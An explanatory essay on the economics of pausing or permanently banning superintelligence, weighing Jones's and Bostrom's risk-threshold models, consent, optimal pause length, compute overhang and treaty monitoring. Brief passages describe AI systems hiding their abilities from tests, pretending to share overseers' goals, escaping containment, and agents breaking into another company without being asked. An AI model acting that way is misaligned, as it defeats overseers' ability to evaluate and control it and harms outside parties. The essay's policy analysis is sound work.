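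His second model is closer to the choice about a permanent ban. Society either adopts the AI, which brings a one-time risk of extinction, or goes without it. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − U₀/U₁, where U₀ is total well-being without the AI and U₁ is total well-being with it if people survive. This is the formula 1 − 1/G, where G = U₁/U₀.

Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. Jones discounts the future at an effective rate of 1% a year, before allowing for deaths. The AI either raises growth to 10% or makes consumption infinite at once, and it may also halve the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200. These are the highest risks the model accepts:

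| Value of γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

In Jones's model, infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7% when γ is 2, because well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite consumption would therefore make life at most one-sixth better than it is now, which would justify a risk of up to 14%. But ordinary growth would take people part of the way to that ceiling without any AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7%.

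This ceiling does not apply to longer life. A person who lives twice as long gets twice as many years of well-being, and extinction would take away the same kind of years. In this model, doubling lifespans would justify a 25% risk of extinction even with no gain in consumption, or 50% if Jones did not discount the future. Bostrom's threshold is so much higher because he assumes that lifespans grow 35-fold and, in his simplest comparison, does not discount the future.

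*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds that a planner tolerates very little existential risk when risk aversion (Jones's γ) is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth. When γ is 1 or less, the planner tolerates far more. Jones prefers values above 1, which are also favored in much of the economics literature. With lower values, people would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, an implication he finds unappealing.

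Jones and Bostrom both expect the threshold to vary from person to person. Jones points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption and so have more reason to accept the risk. Bostrom adds that old or ill people have less to lose. A comfortable, healthy 30-year-old might reasonably want a ban that a dying person would reasonably oppose, even if they agreed about how large the risk was.

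Jones notes that it may be best to delay using AI while people can still make it safer. Calculations like his apply once the risk cannot be reduced further, so his percentages are limits on the risk that remains at that point. Someone who accepts the table's 29% limit and thinks the present risk is 40% has a reason to wait, but not yet a reason to give up superintelligence for good.

### Do future people count?

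Counting future people raises the value of a world without superintelligence, but it also raises the value of a good outcome with it. The level of risk that would justify a permanent ban depends only on the ratio between these two values, so counting future people does not automatically make a ban more attractive. In Jones's first model, population size and the discount rate cancel out.

Future generations can raise or lower the acceptable risk in Jones's second model. When Jones discounts the future less, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption (with γ at 2) falls from 7% to 3%. The gain from the AI is limited because people would eventually have become rich anyway, while extinction would eliminate a very long future. But if the AI also halves the death rate, discounting the future less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

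The 91% should not be taken too seriously. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever, and his discount rate is low enough for this to add enormously to total welfare. In his simpler example, where the same number of people are born each year and there is no discounting of the future, doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50%.

Someone who cares about the very distant future might think superintelligence is the only way for people to settle other star systems. For that person, G could be in the millions and the threshold very close to 100%. The same person might still want to wait for centuries. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Concern for future generations can therefore be a strong reason both for a long pause and against a permanent ban.

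Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base their policy on the usual argument from future generations, because it implies reducing existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Häggström also thinks the case for action on AI doesn't need to appeal to future generations, since he believes AI might kill people alive today.

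### Would a world run by machines be good?

So far G has been above 1, but some people think that even a successful superintelligence would make the world worse. If G is 0.9, the threshold is below zero, so a permanent ban is better even if superintelligence is perfectly safe. People who believe that human thought should always lead, or that an ordinary human life is enough, may see it this way and so can favor a ban without estimating the risk.

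In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom argued that human life could still have meaning after machines took over all the work. Häggström suspects that most readers will find the book's scenarios repellent. A few people go much further than Bostrom and would welcome AI replacing humanity. They would not give human extinction a value of 0 if the remaining machines led good lives.

### What is a world without superintelligence worth?

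A world that never builds superintelligence is worth 1 by definition, so anything that would improve that world lowers G. Narrower AI might do this. If specialised systems could raise the remaining life expectancy in Bostrom's example from 40 years to 400, superintelligence would make lives only 3.5 times as long, and the threshold would fall from 97% to 71%. If narrower AI could achieve the full 1,400 years, longer life would be no reason to build superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre's proposal would leave companies free to develop narrow tools, so some of these gains might still be possible.

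Other dangers have the opposite effect. Suppose a world without superintelligence has a probability d of destroying itself, perhaps in a nuclear war or a pandemic, and superintelligence would prevent this. If H is the value of a good outcome compared with a world that avoided those dangers by itself, the threshold becomes

1 − (1 − d)/H.

If H is 1.1 and d is 10%, the threshold is 18%, twice what it would be without the other dangers. If superintelligence brought no benefit except preventing such disasters, H would be 1 and the threshold would equal d. Aaronson defends his 2% partly with the hope that AI might save humanity from other threats.

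The comparison also assumes that the ban works. If somebody might carelessly build a superintelligence in secret, a world with a permanent ban is worth less than 1, so building superintelligence carefully in the open looks better by comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares expect any ban to fail eventually.

### May anyone impose the gamble without consent?

Häggström imagines a taxi driver who asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap in a drawbridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström says Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

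If this is right, a good expected value isn't enough to justify the gamble. Bostrom's comparison with surgery strengthens the objection, because doctors need a patient's permission to operate even when the operation would clearly help. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper "says not a word about consent" and calls this omission shockingly elitist.

The usual answer is that nobody could do anything on a large scale if every affected person had a veto. Häggström accepts this and asks instead for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. In his earlier paper, he wanted elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it.

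However, the veto could be limited to projects that might kill everyone. There have been very few of those, so it would have allowed nearly all of modern technology. Häggström's example of such a project is the first test of an atomic bomb, in 1945. Physicists had considered whether it might ignite the atmosphere and thought this very unlikely, although their report called for further work. Even a veto this limited would amount to a permanent ban that no evidence about safety could lift, because at least one of the world's eight billion people would be certain to use it.

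A permanent ban also affects people who have not consented to it. A patient with a fatal disease might accept the gamble, but a ban would take away the chance of a cure. Many people think this is less serious than killing someone who refused the gamble, because a ban leaves the patient no worse off than before. The patient's loss is still a reason to let everyone vote, and a majority could allow superintelligence as well as forbid it. Häggström's requirement is therefore a condition for lifting a ban, much like the 2025 Statement's condition of public support.

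Voters would still need to decide how much risk was too much. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. Anyone who refused because the longer life was not worth that risk to them would have a G below about 1.01. Others might refuse because they think it wrong to gamble with everyone's lives for any benefit, a view the formula does not represent.

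### Could a catastrophe be worse than extinction?

Jones sets the value of death at 0 because his model needs a fixed point, but some outcomes could be worse than death. A superintelligence might keep people alive in misery, or help a dictator to rule forever. If K is the value of a catastrophe, building superintelligence is worth (1 − r) × G + r × K, and the threshold becomes

(G − 1)/(G − K).

When G is 2, the threshold is 50% if K is 0, 33% if K is −1 and about 8% if K is −10. A person who thinks the worst outcomes are terrible and likely could want a permanent ban even at quite a low risk. The formula can therefore account for this objection, but the 9%, 50% and 90% in the first table are too high for anyone who raises it.

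Bostrom also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case he says the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly reach 100%. On his figures, if a takeover spared 3% of people and they lived for 1,400 years each, they would have slightly more years of life in total than everybody would have had without superintelligence. But this total ignores who gets those years, and few people would accept the outcome when the other 97% had died.

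### Are the probabilities too uncertain to use?

Häggström says there are no reliable estimates of the chance that a new AI model will cause a catastrophe. In Jones's first model, with γ at 1, the best choice is to use AI for 40 years if the yearly risk is 1%, and never to use it if the risk is 2%. No expert can estimate the risk precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

An estimate of r has to be precise only when it is close to a person's threshold. Someone with a G of 10 should reject a permanent ban whether r is 5% or 60%, and someone with a G of 1.1 should want one whether r is 15% or 60%.

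Uncertainty about r is also a reason to prefer a conditional prohibition, if people can learn more about r. Suppose G is 2 and r is equally likely to be 20% or 90%. The average, 55%, is above the 50% threshold, so if people had to decide today, they should choose a permanent ban. But if research could reveal the true value of r first, they could wait and build superintelligence only if r turned out to be 20%.

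| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build without finding out the risk | 0.45 × 2 = 0.9 |
| Permanent ban | 1 |
| Prohibit until the risk is known, then build only if it is 20% | ½ × (0.8 × 2) + ½ × 1 = 1.3 |

Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a more complicated model, in which nobody knows how dangerous the first system is and researchers keep testing it. A more dangerous system fails the tests more often, so the best policy is to launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

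This works only if the tests are informative. Häggström argues that a model clever enough to recognise a test could hide its abilities, and that no finite number of tests can cover every situation the model will meet. If he is right, a dangerous system might pass them as often as a safe one, so the tests would not help people decide. In the example above, people who could never learn whether the risk was 20% or 90% would be better off with a permanent ban.

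### Is the risk a fixed lottery?

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice", because the choices of developers and governments affect the risk. This is a good objection to basing a permanent ban on today's risk, but a weaker one to basing it on r, which already allows for people making better choices. Amodei accepts that the risk can never be zero, so his r is above zero too, though he expects it to be very small.

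If spending money can reduce the risk, it would make sense to spend a good deal before giving up superintelligence. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if future generations are given no weight. He notes that, based on the value Americans place on their lives, each would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death.

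The value of r also depends on how carefully developers act. Suppose careful developers could reduce the risk to 1%, but companies in a race would leave it at 20%. If G is 1.1, superintelligence is worth building in the first case but not in the second. Someone could accept everything Amodei says about careful development and still want a permanent ban because they don't believe people will ever be careful enough.

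A permanent ban needs governments that can stop everyone in the world from building superintelligence, and such governments could also make an exception for a careful project. They would have to judge whether the project was careful, which is much harder than checking that nobody is building anything. Someone who trusts governments to enforce a ban but not to recognise a safe design has a consistent reason to make the ban permanent, even if they believe a safe design exists.

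## How long a pause is worth its cost?

A pause lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays advanced AI. Extending it is worthwhile as long as another year of waiting raises the chance of success enough to outweigh the losses from that year's delay. The best length depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk and whose losses people count. If the risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, the best pause is about two years for someone who counts only people alive today, and more than a century for someone who worries only about lost time in a very long future.

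### When to stop waiting

Assume that people will build superintelligence eventually and only have to choose when. Let p(t) be the risk of catastrophe if they build it after waiting t years, and let c be the share of the benefit that each year of delay costs. Delay has a cost because patients die before a cure arrives, because a war or pandemic might strike first, and because people prefer good things sooner. Compared with a certain success today, building after t years is worth

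e^(−ct) × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting longer pays while

(yearly fall in risk) / (chance of success) > c.

The rule divides by the chance of success because a delay costs nothing in the cases where the project would have failed anyway.

If a risk starts at 20% and halves every five years, and each year of delay loses 1% of the benefit, a one-year pause lowers the risk to 17.4% and raises the chance of success from 80% to 82.6%. That is a relative improvement of about 3%, compared with a 1% loss from the delay. Later years of the pause add less because less risk remains.

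| Length of pause | Risk when building | Yearly gain from waiting longer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 3.5% | 0.800 |
| 5 years | 10% | 1.5% | 0.856 |
| 8 years | 6.6% | 1.0% | 0.862 |
| 10 years | 5% | 0.7% | 0.860 |
| 20 years | 1.3% | 0.2% | 0.809 |

The best pause is about eight years long, but five or ten years would be nearly as good. A pause of 21 years would be no better than none, even though it would cut the risk to about 1%.

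If the risk starts at 5%, no pause is worthwhile, because the first year of waiting would improve the chance of success by only 0.7%. If time does not reduce the risk at all, a temporary pause would leave people worse off, because they would lose time and still face the same risk later. The only sensible choices would then be to build now or, if the risk is above the threshold for a permanent ban, never to build.

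This calculation leaves out the value of the years that people live through during the pause. Counting them makes waiting slightly cheaper.

### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom does count those years in his 2026 paper, which considers only people alive today. He turns his life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years into yearly death rates: m₀ is 1/40, or 2.5%, before superintelligence, and m₁ is 1/1,400 after a successful launch. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and shrinks at a rate r as safety research advances. Launching after t years gives each person, on average,

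(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years of life. The part before the plus sign is the years lived during the wait. The rest is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years. The best launch date is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

or immediately if this is negative.

With the risk from the worked example, Bostrom's formula gives a pause of about two years rather than eight, because each year of delay now means a 2.5% loss. Counting the years lived during the wait lengthens the pause by only two or three months, since they are few compared with 1,400.

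These are some of the delays he reports:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

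(The 31 years comes from his formula. Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years there, the same as in the cell beside it, which seems to be a slip.)

The case for an early launch is stronger when safety research is either very fast, because it is soon finished, or very slow, because people gain little by waiting. Long pauses make sense only when the risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

In the model, the optimal launch date also comes while the risk is still high. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that date comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by almost two percentage points, but one person in forty would die in the meantime.

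Some of these results change a lot with the assumptions. With an initial risk of 50% and research that removes 1% of that risk a year, the optimal delay in the model is zero. If people discount the future by 3% a year, it rises to 29 years, because there is less to gain from hurrying. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good as life now, the optimal delay falls back to zero.

### Why the pause should come late

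Bostrom then drops the unrealistic assumption that safety progresses at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with the research, so he expects a burst of progress that soon slows down. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months after AGI becomes possible, then 25% a year for one year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

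On these numbers, the first 16 months of a pause remove nearly half of the risk. At the 5% rate, the next five years remove less than a quarter of what is left. The best pause is therefore often 1.3 years (about 16 months), when progress slows. For example, the best pause in the model is 1.3 years if AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 50%, and research removes 5% of it a year until AGI arrives.

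Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could reach AGI sooner. In the same scenario with an initial risk of 20%, he finds that they should build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 3.7 years before AGI would otherwise have existed. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026), in his newsletter *Import AI 445*, concluded from the paper that a pause "might make sense at the very end of the exponential" but is risky.

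Tests can also change the best length for a pause. Bostrom imagines tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five. In one scenario, even such crude tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. The average risk at launch rises from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people are better off overall because they wait mainly when waiting is useful.

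The advice to hurry and then pause depends on someone being able to stop at the right moment. Bostrom thinks the least troublesome pause is for the leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leaders are only a few months apart, a gap shorter than most of the pauses his model recommends. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

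The case for a late pause also depends on developers keeping the finished system contained. Researchers would spend the pause working with a system that might be able to escape, and OpenAI's agents have already broken into another company without being asked to. If holding an unreleased AGI carried a 5% risk of disaster a year, the annual loss from waiting would rise from 2.5% to 7.5%, and much of that case would disappear. An earlier pause, with weaker models, would teach researchers less but be safer.

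### Counting future generations

Bostrom had reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which counted everyone who might ever live. He argued that advanced technology could support an enormous number of happy lives across the reachable universe, so every year of delay wastes a great many of them. But extinction would waste all of them, so he concluded that utilitarians should try to maximise the chance that humanity ever reaches that future, rather than how soon it does.

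Even a small reduction in extinction risk could justify a long pause, because the future could be very long. If it would last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of it, so cutting the risk of losing all of it by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years.

Even so, the best pause is about 124 years long, not millions, given the risk from the worked example and a cost of one billionth a year. By then the risk is below one in 100 million, so a longer pause would gain almost nothing.

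The best pause is much shorter if other dangers are counted. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) weighs the benefit of delay against the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases. In the model, the best time to launch is when another year's wait would improve the chance of success by only as much as that yearly chance of extinction. If other causes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year and research cuts the AI risk by a tenth each year, people should wait until the AI risk is about 1%. If the other dangers never go away, people should eventually launch the AI however dangerous it is, because otherwise humanity is certain to die out.

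| What the delay costs | Yearly cost | Best pause | Risk when building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive today | 2.5% | 2 years | 15% |
| The worked example | 1% | 8 years | 7% |
| Extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 24 years | 0.7% |
| Lost time in a billion-year future | 0.0000001% | 124 years | Less than one in 100 million |

Every row assumes a risk that starts at 20% and halves every five years, and leaves out the value of the years spent waiting. People who agree about the danger and the pace of research could therefore still want pauses as different as 2 years and 24 years.

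Scott Alexander takes a middle position, favouring short, carefully designed pauses. In 2023 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that AI had roughly a 20% chance of destroying the world, but that without AI, civilisation had a better than even chance of being dead or in steep decline within 100 years. An even chance spread equally over a century is about 0.7% a year, which would justify a pause of about ten years. He expects the dangers other than AI to take a few generations to become serious, so the early years of a pause would add less risk than that.

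Binder applies the same formula to countries. A government that put its chance of being destroyed in a nuclear war at 1% a year would launch advanced AI once the risk fell to about 9%, though humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 1%. If researchers then published a technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch immediately. This could leave humanity in more danger than before the technique existed, when the government had a reason to hold back.

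People also dispute whether utilitarians should accept the 2003 conclusion when the threat is AI. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the supposedly utilitarian case for delay usually rests on other values. To favor delay, a utilitarian would need to believe, for example, that the AIs replacing humanity would have no morally important experiences, or that they would cause immense suffering. This is a fair challenge to strict utilitarians, but most people would consider everyone's death a terrible loss whatever the AIs went on to feel.

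### Replies to the 2026 paper

Most critics of the 2026 paper objected that it left out future people. One commenter compared its outlook to that of someone who would kill anybody to avoid dying, and called this "deeply sociopathic". The commenter added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

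Bostrom answered that he does not think this view is correct as it stands, but sees it as one part of a more plausible view and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people in the distant future. His critic replied that caring less about future people is quite different from not minding whether humanity ends.

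Another participant doubted that people care much about the distant future. Birth rates are falling, and in one study people asked directly did not find extinction uniquely bad. But the critic's point holds even if people care only moderately about the distant future. In the worked example, a person who cares as much about humanity's future as about everyone now alive should want a pause of about seven years, while someone who cares only about the living should want two.

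The researcher Jan Kulveit objected that even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives. They want their children to be happy and the world to continue, and some want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for relatives can also give people a reason to want superintelligence sooner, for example if their parents are elderly. That reply applies to parents and children who are both alive, but not to a wish for the world to continue, which he said he would have to treat separately.

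Häggström, who also criticises the paper for ignoring consent, accuses Bostrom of giving himself an excuse. If anyone objects to the reckless conclusions, Bostrom can say that he was only calculating what one moral view implies. Bostrom does write that the paper supports no particular policy, but he also writes, in his own voice, that building superintelligence is like surgery for a fatal condition. A policymaker who read only the summary could easily take that as advice. Häggström writes that this prospect gives him nightmares.

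One commenter asked why the paper gives no probability that ordinary medical research will greatly extend life within a few decades. Bostrom agrees that such progress would be a reason to wait longer. In one scenario where AGI is already possible and the risk is 50%, he finds that the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if the death rate first drops to the level he expects from superintelligence. If people also discount the future by 1.5% a year instead of 3%, the best pause grows to 14.9 years. He thinks such progress is unlikely to come quickly without AGI, mainly because clinical trials are slow.

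### What would the time buy?

All of these calculations depend on how fast waiting reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Arguments for a short pause and for a very long one use different guesses about that rate.

People who favour a short, late pause think that safety researchers learn mostly from advanced models. Amodei's belief that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends on this. In the 2023 debate Astral Codex Ten described, Nora Belrose argued that theorising about alignment before there were interesting AIs to study had been worse than useless, because it led researchers into dead ends that still confuse them. Her main example was Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Daniel Filan replied that the book had got some things right and had described something like the direction alignment research later took.

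If Belrose is right, a pause on developing new models will eventually slow safety research too. Researchers would make the easiest discoveries about existing models first and then find less and less. She also feared that governments would require approval for safety experiments that might make AI more capable, which would slow the research further. By this reasoning, several short pauses, each after a new level of capability, would be better than one long pause.

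If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that alignment needs smarter researchers, the risk would hardly change for most of a long pause and then drop steeply.

A steep drop late in the pause makes the simple stopping rule misleading. Binder notes that the rule compares only one moment with the next, so it can tell people to stop waiting just before a long wait would have paid off. For instance, the risk might stay at 95% for 30 years and then fall to 10% when better researchers solve the problem. With a 1% yearly cost of delay:

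- building now is worth 0.05;
- building after two years is worth 0.049;
- building after 30 years is worth 0.67.

A short pause would be slightly worse than no pause, and a long one would be 13 times as good. The long pause would still be more than eight times as good if each year of delay reduced its value by 2.5%, the rate at which people now alive die in Bostrom's model. Someone who considers only people now alive can therefore support a pause of decades if they share Yudkowsky and Soares's beliefs about the risk and about what better researchers could do.

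If those researchers never arrived or could not solve the problem, the 30-year pause would have achieved nothing. On these numbers, the pause would still be a good bet if it had only a one-in-five chance of working, but it would be a poor one for somebody who thinks the present risk is 10%.

David Manheim took part in the 2023 debate and came away convinced that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values. He expected evidence to reduce the disagreement over time, but so far people have struggled to agree on what the evidence shows. Belrose was encouraged that developers could train language models to behave as intended, while others replied that such training might produce a system that says nice things to the people in charge but has different goals.

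### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Waiting could also make the risk worse, because if chips kept improving during a pause, AI could jump ahead afterward. This is known as compute overhang.

Suppose the largest training run developers can manage triples in size every year. Without a pause, they would scale up in four steps over four years and could study each model before building the next. After a four-year pause, their first new model could use 81 times as much computation as the last one. Alexander thinks gradual progress is safer because developers can find and fix problems while their systems are still fairly simple. Bostrom adds that better algorithms could also accumulate during a pause, and that society would have missed the chance to get used to weaker AI.

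An overhang would have to be quite harmful to cancel the benefit of a good pause. In the worked example, waiting eight years reduces the risk from 20% to 6.6%. The jump in computing power would have to double that risk, to about 13%, before people would have done better not to pause. But if computing power kept growing at the same rate for eight years, developers would have more than 6,000 times as much as before, and nobody knows how dangerous such a jump would be.

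That much growth is unlikely during a long halt. Alexander was discussing a six-month pause when he wrote that it would not slow hardware at all. If governments stopped frontier training for eight years, companies would have far less reason to buy AI chips, and chip makers would have less reason to improve them. The overhang would be smaller as a result, but it would not disappear, because some chips would keep getting better for other uses.

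Governments could also restrict the computing infrastructure and better algorithms that would otherwise build up during a pause. Bostrom notes that the ban Yudkowsky and Soares want covers computing infrastructure and research into algorithms, as well as the AI systems themselves. Such a ban answers the objection more fully than a limit on training runs does, but it would also hold back other work that needs powerful chips, and officials would have to decide which research on algorithms to allow.

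A third reply is that a treaty could end a pause in stages by gradually raising its cap on training runs, as in Finke's example. If regulators tripled the cap every six months after a four-year pause, developers would take two years to use the computing power that had built up, and could test four generations of models during that time.

Belrose doubted that governments would be so patient. If some countries stayed outside the agreement, they would start to catch up, and those that had paused would come under pressure to lift their limits as fast as possible. A gradual exit is therefore much more realistic after a worldwide pause than after one that only the United States and its allies observed.

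## Would a temporary pause become permanent?

A pause on advanced AI could continue long after it had served its purpose, or it could collapse before it had achieved much. Earlier moratoria have failed in both ways. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate about pausing AI, worries that a pause would last too long. MIRI's governance team worries that its proposed treaty might not last long enough, because algorithms improve every year and make a limit on computing power less effective. Which failure is more likely depends partly on what happens under the law if nobody acts.

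### Barnett's argument

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance that legal restrictions would delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end date. He defined advanced AI as systems that could do nearly all intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

He saw three ways this could happen. Governments could write an open-ended pause into law, out of the kind of fear people now have of human cloning. They could adopt a temporary pause and then extend it, as he thinks Germany did with its 2011 moratorium on nuclear power. Or they could leave AI legal but regulate it so strictly that hardly anyone could build it. His example is US nuclear power, where new plants are legal but capacity has been flat since 1990, partly because regulators can keep adding restrictions.

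Barnett expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default. Many people who fear AI worry most about a system that hides its intentions even under close examination. If companies had to prove a new system safe, he did not think they could do it in six months, and he doubted they could do it in decades or perhaps even centuries. Ending the pause would also look more dangerous the longer it lasted, because the compute overhang would grow. Other people might also take over the cause, to protect jobs or to keep things as they were.

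His point about proof depends on how much proof the law requires. One reader replied that a pause of decades would be well worth it for even a 20% chance of becoming 80% sure that AI was safe. The 2025 Statement requires only scientific consensus. The other two reasons would apply under any standard.

Barnett later stressed that he thought it somewhat plausible, but not "very likely", that a short pause would become indefinite. David Manheim, another participant, was not troubled by that prospect. He wanted strong restrictions to continue forever for any system that was not "pretty rigorously provably safe", with exceptions for specific kinds of AI once experts had found them safe.

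Barnett thought an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. It would delay cures for disease and ageing, as well as growth that might make people several orders of magnitude richer. Enforcing it could also damage institutions for a long time. He noted that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after the end of communist rule. In the worst case, which he didn't find particularly plausible, people might come to see a lack of progress as natural and never build advanced AI before some other disaster killed everyone. He was more sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems.

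Barnett expects people to keep extending a pause, but he also thinks a pause could probably not last more than a few decades without a global police state, since any country that broke it could become enormously rich. One commenter replied that governments would almost certainly rather end the pause than accept totalitarianism. If the commenter is right, a pause might still last 20 years, which would be indefinite by Barnett's definition, but it would be unlikely to last forever.

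### The German example

Germany's moratorium is weaker evidence than Barnett suggests, because the country had already decided to give up nuclear power. The government and the electricity companies agreed to a phase-out in 2000, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Germany 2011* (2011). In April 2002, an amended law banned new plants and gave each existing plant a fixed amount of electricity it could still generate, enough for an average life of 32 years, according to *The nuclear phase-out in Germany* by the federal office for nuclear waste safety (BASE).

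In December 2010 a new government loosened the limits but kept the ban on new plants. It extended the operating lives of seven plants by eight years and the other ten by 14 years, according to Clean Energy Wire (2021). The Fukushima disaster in Japan began on 11 March 2011. Within days the German government suspended the extension and shut down the seven oldest reactors, both for three months, so that experts could review the safety of all the plants. In August a new law cancelled the extension and restored the limits of 2002. The seven reactors never restarted, and Germany's last three plants closed in April 2023.

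The ban therefore came from a phase-out that had been law for nine years, not from the moratorium. The moratorium suspended a three-month-old exception to the phase-out, and parliament then abolished the exception.

Part of Barnett's point holds. The owners of seven reactors switched them off for what was supposed to be three months and never restarted them. The safety review does not seem to have decided the outcome. BASE's *After Fukushima* reports that the German plants proved highly robust in stress tests, but the closures went ahead. The government had also asked an ethics commission about the future of nuclear power, and it changed the law after the commission concluded that Germany could manage a complete phase-out within a decade.

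The German case suggests that a temporary pause is most likely to become permanent when a strong movement already wants the activity to end. No country has a law phasing out advanced AI, but 30% of Americans said in a 2025 poll that nobody should ever develop superintelligence. Long-term policies can also be fragile. A new government weakened Germany's 2002 nuclear phase-out after eight years.

### Why a pause might collapse

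In January 2024, a writer who had once argued for an indefinite pause came out against it, with about 60% confidence, on the same forum as Barnett. The essay relies partly on Barnett, but most of its reasons suggest that a pause would fail rather than that it would never end. The writer expected corruption and special interests to create loopholes, some countries to refuse to take part, and companies or individual researchers to defect. The writer also expected computing power to keep growing during a pause, because banks and online shops need it too. The writer preferred restrictions on particularly dangerous abilities and new institutions to stress-test AI systems.

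Rivals could also catch up quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China joined but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably do so within a couple of years.

A limit on computing power would become less effective over time, even if everyone obeyed it. Better algorithms have historically cut the operations needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third each year. MIRI's draft treaty would allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. The H100 is a powerful Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that rate of algorithmic improvement, keeping the same abilities out of reach would require governments to lower the limit to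 about five chips after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three.

Hardware gets cheaper as well. Barnett notes that the price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If both trends continued during a ban, a training run that cost $1 million at the start would cost roughly $1,000 five years later.

A ban would slow these trends. One of Barnett's readers pointed out that if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, manufacturers would have much less reason to improve them. But algorithms sometimes improve suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about as much computation as two years of ordinary progress. Another advance of that size could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

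### What monitoring would have to cover

For this reason the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also argues that if governments control only computing power, AI will keep improving through better data and algorithms. Some research, such as work on training a single model across many scattered computers, could undermine the monitoring.

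Governments would have to find existing AI chips, track new ones as factories make them, and check what people use them for. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips. Under the treaty, if the governing council called for an inspection, a country would have to open the suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

They would also have to keep track of people with AI expertise. MIRI's team estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. The team expects determined intelligence agencies to notice a large secret project, but a few people trying a new approach on ordinary hardware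 would be much harder to find.

Barnett fears where this could lead, and quotes a scenario by Nick Bostrom in which everyone has to wear a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that sends its recordings to the authorities. Bostrom imagined it as a way to stop people from using cheap technologies that could destroy civilisation.

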